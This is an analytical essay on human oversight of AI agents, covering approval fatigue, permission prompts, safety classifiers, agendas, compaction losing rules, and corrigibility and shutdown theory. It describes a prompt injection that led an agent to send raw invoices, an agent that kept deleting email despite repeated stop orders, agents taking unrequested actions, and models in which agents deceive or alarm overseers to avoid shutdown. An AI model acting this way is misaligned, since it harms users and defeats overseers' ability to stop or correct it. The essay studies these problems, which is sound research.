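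A rough calculation shows that approval at these rates would be weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that users approve 97 per cent of harmless commands, and that they approve dangerous ones as often as the testers did, about 86 per cent of the time. About 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands would then be dangerous, barely fewer than the 1 in 1,000 before review. Among refused commands the figure would be about 4.5 in 1,000, so nearly all of them would be harmless.

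### A reviewer who tires

If approval fatigue is the main problem, asking less often should help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model in which asking too often makes an agent less safe. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable until she has handled a certain number of cases, C. After that, her reliability at case number ℓ is

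r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)).

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches a dangerous action 98 per cent of the time at the 26th case, 60 per cent at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. The guard lets dangerous actions through itself if it sends her too few, but if it sends too many, she is worn out when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. At that capacity, the best policy sent her 64 per cent of them, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 per cent when the guard sent her everything.

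An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the model, if the guard sends 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, such an attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends 26 per cent, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

This is a simulation, not a study of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from that assumption, since a reviewer who never tired would do best if she saw everything. The model is useful mainly for showing that someone would have to measure how well real reviewers perform when fresh and how fast they decline.

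Anthropic's figures are discouraging on the second point. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If that is typical, fewer prompts could prevent the share they catch from falling further to 5 per cent, but would not raise the low initial rate.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the skills needed for oversight, and that users have to check the agent while doing their own work. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train models on human feedback, so a careless approval could later teach a model that the action was right. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. But they are right to direct their demands at developers and employers, since a user can't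 do much about an approval prompt that leaves out what she needs to know.

### Better prompts

A permission prompt usually shows only the next step, and sometimes nothing in that step is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reader would probably say yes.

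Their remedy is a prompt that connects the steps. It includes the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a note that the file came from raw invoice rows, with links to the events that show this. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

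| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Only the last step, from the log to the consequence, tests the new design, and the evidence for that step is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new prompt, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

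These volunteers were also much more suspicious than Anthropic's testers. Even with the plainest prompt, they refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, while the testers refused 13.6 per cent. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that reviewing was the volunteers' only job and half of the requests they saw were malicious. People who see a bad request once a month will not stay so alert. Better prompts also take longer to answer. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take a developer 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. If she did as well as the volunteers, she would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The new prompt therefore seems best suited to a few important decisions.

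### Watching instead of approving

Many experienced users have already stopped approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, six months before it changed the default, examined how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions.

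Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent well without approving each step, if they can intervene when it matters. This is close to the idea of standby control and seems right about what oversight needs. The figures support it less than they appear to, because they measure how often people interrupt, not how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. Few of the common reasons for interrupting concerned preventing harm. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

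Anthropic mentions other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the old default pushed beginners towards approving each step. Software is also unusually easy to check because people can test it before they release it, whereas a lawyer has no equivalent test for a contract drafted by an agent.

Whether someone can intervene depends on how fast the agent works and whether she can undo what it does. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. She can wait until the end to intervene if the agent only edits files that have a backup, but she has to act sooner if it is going to email a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents using its public interface were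 irreversible, so a system could perhaps require approval for those and have a person watch the rest.

Anthropic also advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its August test and the volunteers' results both support it. A rule requiring that people be able to intervene would be better, but only if someone tested whether they could.

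### Handing approval to a classifier

Under the August default, a user no longer approves most actions, and the classifier blocks those it judges to be irreversible, destructive or aimed outside her own environment. If the testers' results are any guide, she had little control over individual commands before the change, so she has lost little. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that they approved. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

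Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the test. This omission is important because a program that blocked everything would have caught 100 per cent. One customer, Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, so the classifier doesn't block everything, but this doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and people chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

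The change can improve tracking. At Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because it did not match the request. The block served the user's reasons better than reflexive approval would have.

The classifier sometimes overrides the user, however. It never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if she asks it to. It also disregards permissions she granted earlier if they are broad enough to let any code run. The supplier sets these standards, so it now has much of the control over individual commands. The user keeps control over the arrangement as long as she can change its terms. At the moment she can leave the mode with a keystroke or run the command herself, which makes the classifier more like the friend who holds your passport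 than like Torvald. An employee has less control if the company has fixed the mode for everyone.

She must also know that there is something to change. New sessions on several plans switched to the classifier unless the user had already chosen another default, and the product displayed a notice. Under Simmons's conditions, a user who read the notice, knew how to switch back and did nothing has consented to the new default, but a user who dismissed the notice unread has not, even though the agent behaves the same way for both.

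After the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. She sees fewer prompts this way and may be more alert, but she also has less practice answering them, and they come when the session is already going badly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everything else, the user can stop what the classifier misses only by interrupting the agent in time. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the test did not measure how many of those a person watching the agent would have stopped.

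## Instructions given in advance

An owner who does not want to answer prompts or watch for notices can decide beforehand what her agent may do. She might tell it to pay any invoice under £500 from a supplier the firm has paid before. This is a standing instruction, a rule a person sets in advance for what the system may do later. If a £300 invoice from the usual stationer arrives while she is on a plane, the agent pays it, carrying out a decision she has already made. With a veto window, the same payment would go out only because she had not seen the notice.

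But she decided about this kind of payment without considering this particular one. If a fraudster takes over the stationer's email account and sends new bank details, the payment still fits the wording of her rule. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot specify every permission an agent may need before it starts, because new sub-goals emerge during the work and circumstances change. Of the 21 agent systems in commercial or public use that they examined, 14 still let users write such rules in advance.

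### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that a person who delegates to an agent write a "normative agenda", an explicit statement of the conditions under which the agent works for her. They think a list of permissions is not enough. Their main example is again the head of a research group, whose correspondence agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each reply, she would be doing much of the job herself.

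A human secretary would learn most of the agenda by working in the group, and the head could ask him whether he saw why something mattered. She can't rely on an agent to learn this way, so she has to write her reasons down. The agenda contains four kinds of content, illustrated here for her case:

| Content | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Answer routine mail and protect time for writing |
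| Limits of authority | Which actions, data and people are out of bounds | Book and decline meetings, but never send out unpublished work |
| Considerations | What should guide the agent where no rule decides | The head has a duty to supervise her students |
| Triggers for handing back | When the agent must ask a person | Someone complains, or a request is of an unfamiliar kind |

Considerations differ from ordinary rules because they can give way to other considerations. For example, the agent may normally decline requests from journalists it doesn't know, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator of the head. The head could add that exception to a rule, but another case would soon need a different exception.

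### A week of declined meetings

Suppose the agent declines 15 meetings in a week and 11 of them are with students. Students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots, so the agent has a good reason for each refusal. If the head had reviewed each refusal carefully herself, she would probably have approved all 15. Clearer prompts would not have helped, because the mistake is in the pattern of refusals rather than in any one of them.

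She can see the pattern only by looking at the whole week. Baum and colleagues describe a three-phase cycle in which she specifies the agenda, the agent runs, and she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. On Friday, she might reserve two afternoons for students and tell the agent to ask her before it refuses the same student twice. She had never written down that students take priority, and she may not have known how much she cared about it until the agent acted otherwise. The students can also object, and they may raise reasons she missed.

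Inspection on Friday works well for mistakes she can repair. If the agent refuses a student on Tuesday, the student can come the following Monday. In another example, the agent forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript to several correspondents, each time for a reasonable local purpose, until half a dozen people have it. By Friday, she cannot take the copies back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that, for payments and messages, a checkpoint that appears afterwards "records consent too late". She therefore has to foresee at least the irreversible mistakes and put a limit or a trigger in the agenda before the agent first runs.

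### What would make it control

Baum and colleagues hold that the agenda preserves control because it lets the agent track her distal reasons, such as her duty to her students. This is true only if the agent's behaviour changes when she changes the agenda; otherwise the agenda only records what she wanted. To make the agent follow the agenda, developers can try training it to do so, building restrictions into its decision process, or putting barriers around it, such as a monitor that stops the agent and calls a person.

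They also set three requirements for the system. It must let the principal express reasons, including exceptions and open questions, without reducing them to a flat list of rules. It must keep records that she can compare with the agenda. It must apply her revisions before the next round. They conclude that people should defer using a high-risk agent that cannot meet these requirements, and they think present systems probably fall short. This conclusion is demanding, but it follows from their argument, because if the principal's control comes from the agenda, she cannot claim to control an agent that cannot follow it.

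### Answerable without fault

Suppose the head writes a sensible agenda and inspects the agent's work every week, but the agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she is still answerable. She owes the collaborator an explanation, although he may have no grounds to blame her.

This idea comes from Kiener, one of the four co-authors. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who has taken every care but hits and kills a child. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The driver meets both conditions. The child's parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he would disrespect them by dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He has to answer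 them, but a good answer clears him of blame. Strict liability in law is harsher, because he could not escape it by showing that he had been careful.

Kiener bases his argument on John Gardner's view that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reasons for protecting pedestrians now require the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, not as a proof.

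David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has no judgement to revise. He adds that answerability requires a chance to respond to the reasons against what one did, and the driver had no such chance when the child appeared. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier chance, when he could take precautions such as checking his brakes. Similarly, the head has a chance to guard against leaks she can't foresee individually when she writes and revises the agenda.

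The reply explains why the driver owes the parents more than a witness does. But this may not make him responsible for the death, since he might simply have a special duty to be considerate towards people he has harmed. The collaborator deserves an explanation on either view. However, this kind of answerability is poor evidence of control, because the driver is answerable for a death he could not prevent. Baum and colleagues also allow several people to be fully answerable for one harm. If the agent leaked the draft because its restrictions failed, both the supplier and the head would have to answer for the leak.

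### Luck and appearances

Luck still affects people who write their agendas equally carefully. Two group heads could write identical agendas, but one has no student who needs urgent help that month, while the other has a student who drops out after the agent has turned them away several times. Baum and colleagues reply that answerability does not depend on how things turn out, and that luck affects only whether a head can justify the agenda, can excuse its gaps or must accept blame. The second head has an excuse if she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. This is a good answer about blame, but she still faces a much harder conversation than the first head does. Baum and colleagues accept this as part of occupying a role.

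Baum and colleagues are less convincing about the illusion of control, where written agendas, logs and lists of revisions look like control even if nobody uses them. They admit their framework cannot prevent this, but say its requirements make the pretence identifiable. Identifying it would still require someone to check the logs against the agenda, which is the work that people are pretending to do. A drill would be a better safeguard. An organisation could change one line of the agenda and check whether the agent behaves differently, or put a week of lopsided refusals into the records and see whether the overseer notices.

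### Where an agenda fails

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, partly to determine who is responsible for each. In a specification failure, the principal leaves out something important. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's work with the agenda. These two are usually the principal's fault, although the supplier is at fault if the records are unreadable. The supplier is also responsible for translation failures, where the system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use, and for compliance failures, where the agent does not follow the agenda.

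Automated tools for writing safety rules and translating them into limits on an agent still leave gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a tool that uses a language model to generate safety rules but finds only about 71 per cent of the necessary ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, so that a rule like "never delete anything" can apply to every tool that deletes. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered.

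Whether an agent follows a rule depends heavily on how the system enforces it. Ordinary software can reliably keep an agent out of a folder. But Wang and colleagues point out that when a user writes rules in plain language, enforcement usually depends on the same model the rules are meant to restrain.

The agent may also lose the rules when its history becomes too long for the model to process and the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can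 recover its goal and progress from the files it is working on, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The agent can therefore keep working toward its goal without the rules that were meant to limit it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeys at first, but after a summary of the conversation omits the instruction, it deletes ten emails without approval. In tests, storing such instructions separately from the summary preserved over 90 per cent of them. A supplier can make this change, but a user may not know that the conversation has been summarised.

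Inspection failures are harder to fix because they depend on what people do with the records. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Thorough later review would make this less of a problem, and the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did rely mostly on later review. But participants in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors with large effects when they checked an agent's recorded steps. Better displays may not be enough, since the error-finding interface in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

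The agent may also write the report that its principal inspects. If the head reads on Friday that the agent "declined low-priority requests", she learns nothing about the students. She needs a list of the people it refused, taken from the calendar rather than the agent's own account.

### When people write the rules

Even with reliable enforcement, people have to write rules that determine what an agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages, were "overreach", meaning that they went beyond the task. Some users may welcome such actions. Most participants in every group, for example,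 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the last group, participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

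| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The second is weak evidence of how well a model can stop an agent, because participants made the final decision on every case of overreach in the automated review group. Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 with approval of each action to 10.9, but did not reliably save time.

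Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule determines when the agent must stop but not what it may do, so it is not a full standing instruction. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. If participants had blocked all 15, the group would still have stopped only about 46 per cent of overreach. The lower protection therefore came mainly from actions that participants approved when the agent asked.

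Yan could not determine why they approved so much. Receiving fewer prompts does not seem to be the reason, since the automated-review group received about the same number and approved less. The reason also cannot be only that stricter people wrote "never" and so received fewer prompts, because the 39.6 per cent already includes everything their rules blocked.

Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. Someone who chooses "ask" has said they prefer to decide case by case, but has not ruled anything out. This can be sensible when the categories are broad. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have stopped every case of overreach, but also six of the eleven necessary actions, including the airport ride. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing necessary, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". They could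 not know beforehand which requests would come.

Before the day began, participants had also said what the agent should do in some similar cases. In 56 cases, the agent later asked for permission to do something the participant had said it should "never" do, and participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, or they may have given in to a plausible request. A "never" rule would have held them to their earlier answer in either case, preventing both mistaken approvals and justified ones. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control did not indicate how much overreach they stopped.

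The day was simulated, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among the 16 people assigned at random. More importantly, a single day cannot show what happens when people use their rules for longer. Yan expects the reduction in prompts to add up over time, and suggests that an agent could propose narrower rules based on repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one particular person. The participants wrote their rules before seeing what the agent would do and never revised them, so the experiment did not test the cycle that Baum and colleagues rely on. Someone who regretted the lounge pass might write a stricter spending rule the next morning, then change "ask" to "allow" after a month of prompts just to make them stop.

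## Whether the system will accept being stopped

The last of the four links in standby control is that the system does as the person directs. In February 2026, this link failed for Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

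At 6.00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

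Yue noticed the problem, judged it correctly and gave the right order within minutes. But her instructions to wait and to stop were only text for a language model to process, and nothing else in the system blocked a deletion if the model didn't comply. As Yan puts it, an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's cooperation. The lost instruction is enough to explain why the deletions began, so the case is not evidence that the agent had any motive to resist her. Most of the theory about stopping machines concerns agents that would have such a motive.

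### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system does four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
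- It tends to repair safety measures such as a stop button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or creates other systems.

By default, having a goal gives a system an incentive to resist being stopped. Suppose the bill-paying agent's only goal is to pay as many invoices as possible. It can't pay any more once the owner switches it off, so an agent that plans ahead would treat the switch as an obstacle, even without any fear of death. The owner would have the same problem if she tried to change the goal to paying only invoices she has checked. The agent would then pay fewer invoices, so it would rate the change as bad by its current goal, even if it could tell that the new goal is what she meant all along.

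*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a related argument by Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, which lead to further choices, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Agents tend to avoid the shutdown state because entering it rules out all later choices.

Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a weak agent shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it.

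One possible solution is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if nobody presses the button and c points for shutting down after a press, and the owner is as likely to press it as not. The agent can deceive her to reduce the chance of a press to one in ten, but then it loses 1 point if it keeps running. Its expected score is 5 + 0.5c if it leaves her alone and 8.1 + 0.1c if it deceives her, so it does better by deceiving her whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead alarm her to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, with the same 1-point loss if it keeps running, it would do better by alarming her whenever c is above 10.25. These figures are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, too small a reward gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, and too large a reward gives it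 a reason to cause one.

At exactly 10 points, the agent gains nothing by influencing whether she presses the button. This is called utility indifference. Its weakness is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how even a trivial gain is enough to make such an agent avoid the button, for instance by putting the button's hardware to another use.

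### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, changed what the machine is trying to achieve. Their robot's goal is to produce whatever is best for a particular human, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to her is U, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
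- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait, and she then allows the action or switches the robot off.

If she judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

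Suppose U, the value of the robot's proposed action, is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for the human overseer to decide has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she switches the robot off if the action would be harmful. The robot therefore does better by its own goal if it leaves the off switch alone.

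Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if e is below one third. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 2, and the robot would do better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random decision to a lightning strike, which can also turn the robot off but carries no information about whether the action was good.

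Real overseers make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If an overseer stops a share F of good actions and lets through a share M of bad ones, waiting is worth 8 − 8F − 4M. An overseer who approved 97 per cent of good actions and 86 per cent of bad ones, roughly the rates in Anthropic's August figures, would make waiting worth about 4.3, barely more than the 4 the machine gets by acting without her. For a machine of this type, careless oversight therefore lets errors through and also removes most of the machine's reason to accept oversight.

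The robot's uncertainty about the goal matters as much as the human's judgement. If the robot is sure that U is +10, waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of a mistake makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer him an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result with a different model. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain what she wants.

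### A machine that is wrong about its goal

The argument assumes that the robot has the right idea of what it is uncertain about. Carey gives an example in which this assumption fails. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's description of human values, so that a very harmful action seems very good. The action is harmful half the time, independently of the error. In the 5 per cent of cases where the error occurs and the action is harmful, the human tells the robot to shut down, but the robot calculates that it should continue, and she loses 50 points. These cases lower her average result by 2.5 points. Since she can never gain more than 2 points, she loses on average whatever she does.

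The faulty robot is still uncertain about her values, as the off-switch game requires. But it judges continuing to be best under every possibility it considers, so her order to stop can't change its decision. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willingly learn the answer from them, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people at all.

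Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about more things isn't a reliable fix, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. That would be far too much to compute, and any shortcuts the programmers took could contain errors of their own. People need a stop button mostly for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on all of them working.

Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that watches for a stop command and overrides everything else. If the robot in the example must obey a shutdown order, the human can gain 0.9 points on average instead of losing. But the human loses again if the robot can bypass the module. Carey therefore adds that the robot must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and should have a small incentive to keep it. Yue's way of killing the processes was rather like such a module,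 but she couldn't reach it from her phone.

### What each side knows

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a robot with exactly the right goal, working for a perfectly rational human, may do better by not waiting for her decision.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

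| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives them an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant waits only when it has modern code and runs legacy code without asking, because legacy code can at worst fail harmlessly.

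If the person overseeing the assistant could see everything it sees, or it could tell her everything it has observed, it could always defer to her without making the outcome worse. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her somewhat more information can make the assistant less willing to defer. Giving the assistant less information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can have the same effect. A better display might therefore improve the results while making a perfectly rational assistant defer less often.

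How worrying this is depends on what "not waiting" means. In the game, acting without asking and disabling the off switch are the same choice. For an agent with standing instructions, they are very different. An owner who lets her agent pay any invoice under £500 wants it to act without asking, but also to stop when she tells it to. The assistant example is a reason to let the agent act without asking, but not to let it block her stop order, at least if deletion takes long enough for her to give one. Even where deferring lowers the payoff, designers can decide that losing 3/4 of a point is acceptable for a machine that always asks. Garber and colleagues describe a trade-off between payoff and deference that designers have to weigh.

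### The shutdown problem

The off-switch game shows when a well-meaning machine would let itself be stopped. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that would let itself be stopped even if its goals were wrong. It must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions. According to the first, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause the press. The second suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, a more patient agent will give up more now to influence whether it is shut down. For example, an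 agent that plans a firm's payments for a whole year has more at stake in a shutdown next month than one that plans only for tonight. This is a problem for developers because people want agents to carry out long projects.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request can also change what an artificial agent does. The request is evidence that continuing would have bad results, and an agent that gives weight to human preferences will also count disobedience itself as a reason to stop. Some recent models have resisted being stopped in experiments, but Thorstad considers these findings too limited to support predictions about catastrophe.

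Thorstad discusses requests to prevent an existential catastrophe, where people would give the strongest possible warning. Everyday requests carry less information. If the owner stops a payment run because she has changed her mind about a supplier, the agent may have little evidence that anything is wrong, so it has to obey simply because she said so. It would do this if it reliably gave weight to her preferences, but Thornley starts from the possibility that developers will fail to make it do so.

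### Making the length of a run irrelevant

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. If the bill-paying agent is going to run for an hour, it prefers to pay more bills correctly in that hour. But it has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, however many bills it could pay in the day, so it has nothing to gain by delaying a shutdown.

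Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, tested the idea on small agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. The training reward led the agents to choose at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that agents trained this way also became significantly less likely to give something up to influence the time of shutdown in new environments. However, collecting coins is much simpler than running a firm's accounts, and these agents had no overseer to outwit.

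Thorstad objects that Thornley's preferences would make an agent less useful. Suppose a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it if that yields more coins. An agent with Thornley's preferences chooses the short game about half the time, even if the long one would yield a thousand times as many coins. Similarly, the bill-paying agent might let its own server subscription lapse and leave next month's bills unpaid. This is a real drawback, but the owner can often avoid it by renewing the subscription herself. She would then decide how long the agent runs, which is part of what she wanted from a stop button.

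Other researchers have changed the goal in different ways. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for turning an existing goal into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that the resulting system obeys the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, and otherwise pursues the goal, and that an extension covers any new agents the system creates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Such an agent provably meets criteria for corrigibility without having to be uncertain about human preferences. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a machine assisting a person, and requires that the machine always has an option it prefers to blocking the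 person's order.

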